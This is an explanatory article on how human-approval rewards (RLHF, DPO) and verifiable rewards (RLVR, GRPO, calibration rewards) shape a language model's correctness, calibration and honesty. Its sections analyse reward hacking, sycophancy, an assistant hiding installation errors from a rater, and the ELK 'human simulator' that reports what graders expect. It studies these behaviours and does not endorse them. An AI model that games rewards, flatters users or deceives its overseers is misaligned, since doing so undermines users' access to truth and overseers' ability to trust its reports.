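# Human Approval and Verifiable Rewards: What Each Teaches a Language Model About Truth

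## The two kinds of reward and what each one measures

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies use it in the later part of training large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and they take the scores from two main kinds of source. The first is approval, where a person, or a model standing in for a person, reads an answer and gives an opinion of it. The second is a fixed check, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. The two scores mostly agree on easy questions with clear answers. They differ when an answer is wrong but persuasive, or right but badly put, and in those cases the choice of reward could affect what a model learns about truth.

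During pretraining, developers adjust a language model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) until it predicts the next fragment of a huge body of writing well. The resulting base model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then usually fine-tune it to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, a grader gives it a numerical score, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make similar answers more or less likely. This cycle repeats thousands of times, and nobody has to supply an ideal answer. The grader can be a judge (a person or model that gives an opinion) or a checker (a program that applies a fixed criterion).

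### Approval from a judge

The standard way to train a model on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most current versions descend from InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. In the first, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. In the second, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, each with a better and a worse answer.

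The pairs go into a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. What ties that number to the human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which also underlies chess ratings:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores predict an even split among raters. If the first answer scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that it wins 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. A wrong prediction adds more to this average when the model is more confident in it.

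The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the score has no fixed zero point. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over three public collections of human comparisons. The answers people had rejected in one collection averaged about 12, while the answers people had preferred in another averaged about −4. A score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt, and it doesn't show on its own whether an answer is true, false or even good.

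In the third step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO pushes the score up. The quantity it maximises is, on average over prompts and answers,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same thing for the model at the start of this step. The second term is a penalty for drift. An answer that the new model produces ten times as readily as the old one costs $2.3\beta$ (the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3). Without it, training tends to find text that the reward model happens to overrate, far from anything a contractor ever ranked. Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language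 model on the winning and losing answers themselves. The information is still only which answer a judge preferred.

Two InstructGPT contractors agreed on which output was better 72.6% of the time. In a side experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the raters whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%. So a reward model predicts a contractor's choice about as well as a second contractor would. But the contractors chose according to instructions from Ouyang and colleagues, who had them put helpfulness to the user first during training and made truthfulness and harmlessness the top priorities only for the final evaluation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier paper on the same method, had already warned that a model that pleases the raters who trained it has fitted those raters, which leaves open whether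 their ratings "capture what we really care about."

### A checker's verdict

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the other approach its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The change to the mathematics is tiny. The objective above stays as it was, drift penalty included, and a verification function takes the place of the reward model:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

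The Tulu team set $\alpha$ to 10 instead of the usual 1. They trained on about 15,000 math problems with known solutions and another 15,000 prompts with constraints that a program can test. For the smaller of two models, accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. The score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, barely changed, going from 56.1 to 55.0.

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the idea much further two months later. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) started from a base model, skipped the imitation stage, and rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning inside the designated tags. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had found that they are prone to reward hacking (a high score without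 the thing the score was meant to measure) during long training runs.

The algorithm behind this result, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, is simple enough to follow by hand. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's runs. The checker marks each one 1 or 0. Each answer then gets an "advantage", its mark relative to the rest of its group:

$$A = \frac{r-\bar r}{s}$$

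Here $r$ is the answer's own mark, $\bar r$ is the average mark in its group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's marks. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each, so a right answer has a stronger effect when it is rare. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is why *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and similar recipes discard such groups. The update then raises the probability of every word fragment in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, up to a cap on the size of each update. Bad reasoning steps get the same credit as good ones if the final answer matches.

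GRPO and RLVR are different things, though people often speak of them as one. GRPO is an algorithm that determines how scores turn into updates, regardless of where the scores come from. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, ran it with learned reward models, and Chang and colleagues use it for their RLHF stage too.

### One answer, three graders

Suppose a user asks how many leap years there were from 1801 to 1900, inclusive, and wants a short Python function that counts them for any range. All three common graders could handle this request. The correct count is 24. The range contains 25 multiples of four, but 1900 is not a leap year because a century year must be divisible by 400.

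The same reply can get different results from a human rater, a reference-answer match and a unit-test suite. Suppose the model replies "25", with a tidy function that counts multiples of four, a friendly explanation and a statement that it is certain. A hurried rater notices the tone, layout and length, and whether the reply addresses the question. A rater who doesn't think of the century rule can't tell this reply from a correct one, and may well rate it higher because it sounds certain. A reference-answer match extracts "25", compares it with the stored "24" and returns 0, regardless of the friendly tone. A unit-test suite runs the function. If the tests happen to cover only 1997–2004 and 2001–2020, the function correctly returns 2 and 5 and passes (a later section covers checks that accept wrong answers).

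If the reply says "24" but its function contains only the line "return 24", it gets full marks from the reference match and fails the tests. The rater's opinion depends on whether the rater reads code. Suppose instead that the number and the function are both right, but the model adds that it is only about 60% sure of the rule for 1900. Both checkers give this reply the same mark as one that claims certainty. The rater might reward the admission as candid or penalize it as indecisive, depending on the rater's temperament and instructions. Both checkers also give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer, which creates an incentive to guess.

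### Who decides, and what gets scored

That example combines two differences that much of the literature also fails to separate. The first is whether the score comes from a judge's opinion or from a checker applying a criterion. The second is whether the score covers only the answer or also how confident the model said it was. Plain RLVR uses a checker and scores only the answer, but other combinations are possible.

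Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, set out the alternative, a method from 2025 called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a probability was from what happened. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81. At 50% the two outcomes earn 0.75 and −0.25. Plain RLVR would have paid 1 and 0 throughout. The checker is the same program with the same reference answer in both cases. So if a model comes out of plain RLVR overconfident, that is a finding about scoring the answer alone, and it would be a mistake to blame checkers as such. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*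 (2026) makes the related point that a deterministic check makes correctness easy to establish and still leaves open what to reward, and by how much.

A judge reads the whole reply, so the model's stated confidence always affects the score somehow, but the judge usually has nothing to check it against. A rater who likes the sound of "I'm certain" has no record of how often the model was right when it sounded that sure.

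Several popular rewards fall between the two kinds. A rubric breaks the quality of an answer into weighted criteria, and a language model marks each one as met or not. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weighted marks combine into a reward between 0 and 1. A criterion such as "states that 1900 was not a leap year" comes close to a checklist item, while "explains the rule clearly" leaves more to judgment. A model's opinion decides both, so rubrics belong with the rewards that depend on a judge. *Autorubric* (2026) calls them "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable". In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same medical and science rubrics under five different model judges, and the results varied substantially with the choice of judge alone. Even the error rates of such judges can depend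 on opinion. The paper on rubric hacking identifies a judge's false positives (criteria it wrongly marks as met) by comparing its marks with the majority vote of a panel of other graders.

A judge with a reference answer is closer to a checker than a judge without one. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses such a judge for evaluation. The judge gets the question, the known answer and the model's answer, and returns a whole number from 1 to 10 based on correctness, completeness and relevance. If it only had to decide whether the two answers match, it would be a noisy checker, but scoring completeness and relevance gives it more discretion.

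Users' thumbs-up clicks are at the opposite end. Users have no rival answer, instruction sheet or reference to guide them, and they are judging a conversation that involves their own views. A user who believes that 1900 was a leap year will give the answer "25" a thumbs-up.

### Models that get both

Hardly any current model has learned from only one kind of reward, and the order varies. Tulu 3 runs imitation, then DPO on preference pairs, then RLVR. Olmo 3, a later model family from the same institute, keeps that order, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). Rufus-Air roughly reverses it, using mathematics and coding checkers early in its eight stages and RLHF at the very end, because Chang and colleagues want the most gameable reward to act for the shortest time. Its RLHF stage uses an off-the-shelf reward model and no new human labels, so the human feedback is second-hand.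 The final DeepSeek-R1 mixes both kinds of reward in its last reinforcement learning stage, which ran for 1,700 steps. Preference rewards were used only in the final 400 because longer exposure risked reward hacking. The preference pairs behind its helpfulness score came from an earlier DeepSeek model, which compared each pair of answers four times.

The two kinds of reward are even harder to separate in more recent pipelines. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the language model itself judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to judge and to answer. DeepSeek then merges more than ten specialist models into one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many iterative rounds of training, whose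 full details their makers do not publish.

Some models' reinforcement learning uses only checkers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained this way on the grounds that every training prompt had an unambiguous programmatic test and a reward model would only have added noise. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with checkers, is about the purest example. But approval can also enter training indirectly. The Tulu team found that RLVR worked best when they initialised PPO's value model, the network that estimates how much reward to expect, from a reward model that had learned human-style preferences. Other companies' chat models wrote many of the example answers in Rufus-Air's imitation stage, and those models' own training may have included human approval.

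This limits what anyone can conclude from a finished model. Comparing checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after a stage gives much better evidence of what that stage did. In Rufus-Air, the RLHF stage raised the win rate on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%, as judged by another model, while the mathematics and instruction-following scores that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. Even in this comparison, earlier stages had shaped the model that RLHF started from, and every later stage changes the same parameters.

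### Correctness, calibration and honesty

"Truth" covers three properties here, and a reward can improve one while leaving another alone or damaging it.

Correctness is agreement between an answer and the world. It belongs to a single answer: "24" is correct and "25" is not.

Calibration is measured over a large set of answers. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence (Puri and colleagues use ten), find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A model that answers yes-or-no questions by coin flip and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though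 it is wrong half the time.

A model is honest when what it says matches what it internally takes to be true. An honest model can still be wrong. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, and a model that had learned this from its training text could answer 25 in good faith when the correct answer is 24. If its internal working favoured 25 but it said 24 because it expected the grader to want that, its answer would be correct but dishonest. A dishonest model can also be well calibrated. If it knew every answer, deliberately got three in ten wrong and reported 70% confidence each time, its calibration error would be zero.

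Honesty is the hardest of these to measure, because it needs some access to the model's beliefs. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) called the model "a big black box" and measured truthfulness instead, by which they meant whether the model's statements about the world were true. On tasks where everything needed was in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The model was more often correct after training on approval, but these figures don't measure its honesty. Judges asked to grade honesty face the same problem. For the preference data behind OLMo 2, the model family before Olmo 3, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. GPT-4o saw only the text, so it could rate only how honest the answers looked.

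### Negotiated correctness

One worry about training on human approval is that a model will come to treat correctness as something to negotiate with its grader instead of a fact to find out. This can be tested by asking a factual question repeatedly with the same evidence, while changing either the user's stated view or what the model believes its grader rewards. A model that treats correctness as a fact gives the same answer every time, so the more the answer changes, the more the model is treating correctness as negotiable.

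*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a user's stated belief shifts a model's answer. It presents the same multiple-choice question twice, once alone and once with an added line such as "I think the answer is B", and records the probability of each option. The model's firmness is the lead, in log-odds, of its own answer over B on the bare question. The push is how much the added line reduces that lead. Suppose a model prefers C to B by 2.0 on the bare question (odds of about 7 to 1) and by 0.5 with the user's claim. The push is 1.5, and the model still answers C. A second model with a lead of 1.0 would switch to B under the same push. Most studies of sycophancy count changed answers, which would make the first model look immune even though it was pushed just as far and only started with a larger lead.

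The requirement to "hold the evidence fixed" is hard to apply because a person's opinion can be evidence. If a professor of the subject thinks the answer is B, a sensible reasoner should move somewhat toward B. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore defines factual sycophancy as updating toward the user's belief "by more than their evidential value justifies". *BASIL* (2025) makes this precise with Bayes' rule, which gives the belief a rational reasoner would hold after seeing the evidence. It also finds that some models update too little to begin with, and social pressure accidentally brings their answers closer to the rational one, so a drop in error doesn't prove that sycophancy has gone away. Yao and colleagues address the problem with controls in which the user's statement carries no information about the question. In one, the user reports having picked an option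 at random. In another, the user merely hopes, for private reasons, that the answer is B. If either statement moves the model's answer more than just mentioning the letter does, the extra movement can't be a response to evidence.

Measuring the grader's influence needs a different method, because a model that is told what its grader likes may recognise the test and adjust its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then give both copies the same task. The difference in the copies' behaviour measures reward-seeking, which they define as causal sensitivity to beliefs about the grader's preferences. This is broader than negotiated correctness, because some of the tasks concern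 coding style, such as whether to write a loop or a more compact expression, where neither choice is factually right or wrong. A difference between the copies is relevant to truth only when one of the two behaviours involves saying something false or breaking the model's word.

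## What theory predicts each reward will teach

RLHF and RLVR share an objective that has an exact solution, so we can calculate what a perfectly trained model would do under either reward before looking at any experiment.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

Written out for a single prompt, the objective given earlier is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}\right]$$

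where the sum runs over every possible answer. An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the maximum in a few lines. Start with a candidate distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and putting the result back into the objective leaves

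$$\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. Training can't change $Z$, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1.

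Suppose a user is sure that 1900 was a leap year and asks the model to confirm it. The starting model correctly answers "no" with probability 0.7 and incorrectly answers "yes" with probability 0.3. With $\beta = 0.5$, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by $e^2$, about 7.39, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged.

| | True "no" | False "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
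| Weight if a judge gives 1 only to "yes" | 0.70 | 2.22 |
| Probability after rescaling | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Weight if a sound checker gives 1 only to "no" | 5.17 | 0.30 |
| Probability after rescaling | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The judge and the checker apply the same factor of 7.39 in opposite directions. The calculation is the same whether a person or a program produced the score, so any difference it predicts between the two kinds of reward must come from which answers each grader overrates.

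The size of the change depends on the drift penalty, $\beta$. With the same judge, the probability of the false answer ends at 0.41 if $\beta$ is 2, at 0.54 if $\beta$ is 1, and above 0.999 if $\beta$ is 0.1. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so Tulu 3's reward of 10 for a correct answer, instead of 1, has the same effect at the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

Real raters disagree, and training exaggerates even a mild lean among them. If 60% of raters prefer the false "yes", the Bradley–Terry formula scores it log(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than "no". At the optimum, the odds of "yes" against "no" grow by a factor of $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If "yes" starts at 30%, it rises to 49% with $\beta$ at 0.5, and to 96% with $\beta$ at 0.1, far above the 60% of raters who preferred it.

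The same arithmetic shows why a finished model can reveal little about its training. Suppose developers run the judge's stage first and the checker's stage second, and measure drift in each stage from the model that entered it. The probability of the true answer falls from 0.70 to 0.24 in the judge's stage, then returns to exactly 0.70 in the checker's. Anyone who tested only the final model would conclude that neither stage had done anything. Reversing the stages would give the same final result because the factors multiply. Developers such as the Rufus-Air team care about the order because of reward hacking over long runs, which this calculation leaves out.

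### When approval amplifies agreement

The worked example assumed a judge who prefers the false answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward learned from human comparisons will have this effect. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and they sort the model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the starting probabilities of agreeing and correcting. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the agreeing and the correcting answers, weighted by how readily the starting model gives each one. (They write $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.) At the optimum, the probability of agreeing changes by

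$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

In the leap-year example this is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (7.39-1)/2.92$, or 0.46, which raises 0.30 to 0.76 as before. More generally, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's answers.

The outcome therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the reward. The product $p_1 p_0$ is largest when the model gives the two answers equal probability, and close to zero when it gives one of them nearly all the probability. If the starting model agreed with the user only 1% of the time, the same biased judge would raise that to 7%. Such a judge has little effect on a model that almost always gives the right answer at the start, unless the drift penalty is very weak.

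When the penalty is strong, whether training increases agreement depends only on whether agreeing answers score higher on average. When it is weak, a few extreme scores can decide the result. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 99 out of 100 agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining one scores 3. Corrections then average 0.5 and agreeing answers 0.03. If the model starts at 30% agreement, training with the penalty $\beta$ at 2 lowers it to 26%. Training with $\beta$ at 0.5 raises it to 44%, because the answer that scores 3 gets a weight of $e^{3/0.5}$, about 403, and dominates the average weight of agreeing answers. A developer who checked only average scores would wrongly judge this reward model safe.

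Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap in average scores back to the raters. Only pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction can show whether agreement itself gets a higher score. They average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer over these pairs. If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has enough data to learn them exactly, this average equals the gap in average scores. If the fit is slightly off, the average still has the same sign as the gap whenever it is large enough compared with the error of the fit.

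An average of log-odds can differ from a majority vote because it gives strong preferences more weight. Suppose raters choose agreement over correction 55 times out of 100 in nine of every ten mixed pairs. In the tenth, the correction is especially clear, and they choose it 99 times out of 100. The log-odds of agreement are +0.20 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, so the average is −0.28 and the reward favours correction. This suggests that a modest number of corrections that almost nobody rejects could outweigh a widespread mild preference for agreement.

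Raters may lean towards agreement because they find it kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the answer, as with a thumbs-up button, because the belief in the prompt is then the grader's own.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward for any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level is $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if that is negative. In the leap-year example, the penalty is 1, which cancels the judge's bonus and returns the false answer's probability to 30%. The model trained with this penalty is closer to the ordinary RLHF model than any other model that agrees no more often than the starting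 model. The penalty removes the sycophancy that RLHF adds, but not any that the starting model already had.

Applying the penalty requires a program that can detect agreement, which is often implicit. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model might learn to exploit the detector's errors. A more basic difficulty is that someone has to know which user beliefs are false. A developer who knew this for every prompt could use it to reward true answers directly, so the penalty seems most useful where labels exist for some prompts and it generalises to others.

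To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers a higher score on the rest. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. However, the model was instructed to agree or to correct, so the scores may not match those of answers it would give without those instructions.

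A checker can also be biased, which Shapira and colleagues regard as a failure of specification. But a 0-or-1 checker that accepts every right answer can never reward a wrong answer more than a right one. Suppose a model starts with 50% right answers, 20% wrong answers that pass the tests, and 30% wrong answers that fail. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the optimum has 68%, 27% and 5%, respectively. Wrong answers that pass become more common, but right answers grow by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A judge, by contrast, can reward a pleasing falsehood more than the truth, and the falsehood can then become more common than the truth.

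### Guessing and the price of an error

All of this assumes that training can raise the probability of the right answer to each question separately. For a question that the model has never seen and can't work out, training can only teach a general policy, such as always guessing or saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses the choice between such policies.

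"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that a well-calibrated base model will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The clearest case is facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, the base model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" to such questions, but 0-or-1 scoring gives it no incentive to. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing scores better on average whatever the model believes, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of being right.

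The strength of the pull toward guessing depends on $\beta$. Suppose a model guesses on half of such questions and abstains on the rest, and training can change only that proportion. Training then multiplies the odds of guessing by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, which raises guessing from 50% to 55% when $\beta$ is 0.5 and to 73% when $\beta$ is 0.1. Abstaining is never the better policy under this score, but a model that abstains very often before training could still abstain often afterward.

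Training puts similar pressure on calibration. On a batch of questions it can't tell apart, a model might start out giving one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, matching how often each is right. The average rewards are then 0.7 and 0.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.5 the optimum gives the likelier answer 84% of the time. The model scores better, but how often it gives each answer no longer matches how often that answer is right. For confidence that a model states in words, a proper scoring rule (a reward that is highest on average when stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, like the Brier term in RLCR) removes the incentive to overstate. A later section covers the experiments.

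Kalai and colleagues propose to charge for errors. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence above which the designer wants the model to answer. A model with a chance $c$ of being right expects

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3. (The 2025 text misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model that is 80% sure expects $0.8-0.6=0.2$ points and should answer. At 70% it expects $0.7-0.9=-0.2$ and should abstain. The guess with a 10% chance now loses 2.6 points on average.

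They criticize benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers against a rubric, but admitting ignorance may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a fabrication. Benchmarks affect training indirectly, because developers choose data and methods that raise the scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. In plain RLVR the effect is direct, because the same 0-or-1 scoring rule is the training reward.

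With 0-or-1 rewards, GRPO discourages an honest "I don't know" exactly as much as a fabricated answer. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that if a fraction $p$ of the answers to a question are right, every output that earns 0, including an abstention, gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In the earlier group of 16 answers with 4 right, suppose that 3 of the other 12 are "I don't know". Those 3 get −0.58, the same as the 9 wrong answers. If wrong answers earned −3 instead of 0, the advantages would be +1.35 for right answers, +0.80 for "I don't know" and −0.87 for wrong answers, so training would encourage abstention on this question.

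Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so only questions it sometimes gets right train it not to abstain. Theory can't settle whether this habit generalises to questions the model can never answer, where bluffing does the most harm. A later section covers measurements of bluffing.

A judge could do better or worse than a 0-or-1 checker, because a judge can give partial credit for candour but can also miss errors. Suppose a guess has a 10% chance of being right, and the judge misses half of all wrong answers and gives them the full mark of 1. The guess then scores 0.55 on average, so abstaining scores higher only if the judge gives "I don't know" more than 0.55. With a checker that catches every error, the threshold would be 0.1.

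### Judges who see only part of what happened

Missed errors become a larger problem when a model acts out of the judge's sight, such as by running commands or reading web pages. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only a log, forms beliefs about what happened, and scores the model according to those beliefs. If comparisons are unlimited and the events fully determine the log, both RLHF and DPO select the behaviour that looks best to the rater.

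The paper defines two ways a model can look good without being good. In "deceptive inflation", the model looks better than the truly best behaviour would because it makes the rater overestimate it more. In "overjustification", the model makes the rater underestimate it less than the best behaviour would, but does a worse job overall, like a student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done. According to the paper's main theorem, a model that is optimal in appearance but not in fact must show at least one of these faults when compared with a model that is optimal in fact but not in appearance.

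In their example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installing graphics software can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it. Suppose, using invented values, that the rater values an untouched system at 0, an openly reported failure at −1 and a hidden failure at −3. If the rater believes with probability $p$ that a log that doesn't mention the software hides a failure, the log's expected value is $-3p$. Hiding the failure therefore scores higher than reporting it whenever $p$ is below one-third, even though the rater would rank hiding last if they knew the facts.

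Suspicious raters can also reward the wrong behavior. In the second example, a successful installation prints nothing by default, but the assistant can produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater tends to interpret silence as a skipped task, the assistant does best by producing the log anyway. So teaching raters to be more sceptical doesn't solve the problem in general. They need to judge correctly how often silence means a failure, and that depends on the model they are training.

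Lang and colleagues also ask whether building the rater's beliefs into the reward model would help. In four simulated tests, this change produced the best behaviour in three cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the command that hides errors, so the reward model can't learn how much the rater dislikes the command itself from any number of comparisons.

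Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe what a model might learn in such a case. They imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a vault, with a network that predicts what the camera will show. Some plans would fool the camera, and the network must in some sense represent this to predict the picture. The developers add a component called a reporter, with access to the network's internal workings, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers, but only for situations simple enough that they are confident of the answer.

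Two different kinds of reporter would score well in training. A "direct translator" puts into words what the network has computed about the diamond. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and reports that. As long as people label every training example correctly, the two give the same answers and get the same scores. Their answers differ only when someone has tampered with the camera so well that no person could tell. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

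Labelling errors break the tie in favour of the simulator, which is the wrong reporter. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training examples, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990. This is the most precise version of the worry about negotiated correctness, because the simulator has learned to give whatever answer the grader would give. A checker that compares answers with a key has the same weakness if people wrote the key from their own beliefs. If the person who wrote the key forgot the century rule, the key contains "25", and a model gets full marks for predicting that mistake. Running code or checking a formal proof avoids this particular problem because the score doesn't depend on anyone's belief about the result.

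Simple fixes have not held up. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the state of the network, on the idea that a simulator would ignore that state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible, so its answers vary as required but are no more truthful.

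Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider worst cases, counting a training method as a failure if they can describe any plausible situation in which it produces the simulator. Their argument therefore doesn't estimate how likely that outcome is, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training.

### From the optimum to a trained model

Real training can stop far short of the optimum. Mroueh proves that GRPO with 0-or-1 rewards, repeated to convergence, ends with a higher success rate than it started with. Mroueh also tested this on a small Qwen model with grade-school mathematics problems. With the test's drift penalty of 0.1, the formula implies near-certain success on any question that the starting model solves even once in a thousand tries, but the average success rate on test questions rose only from 21% to 37.5%. It fell short partly because the model had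 not trained on those questions, and partly because it trained for a single pass with a limited number of samples. The analysis also leaves out GRPO's cap on the size of each update. The theory did better on questions the starting model never solved, where it predicts no improvement and there was little.

The optimum multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so it can't produce an answer that the starting model never gives. In practice, training also can't reward an answer that never appears among the samples. These limits apply to good habits as well as right answers. For example, a penalty for errors makes "I don't know" the best reply to many questions, but training with that penalty won't teach the reply to a model that never gives it.

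A model can also respond too weakly to incentives it has been told about. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions, each stating the scoring rule. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. They were answering when their chance of being right was too low for the penalty. This tests how finished models respond to instructions and doesn't show what training on the same penalties would do.

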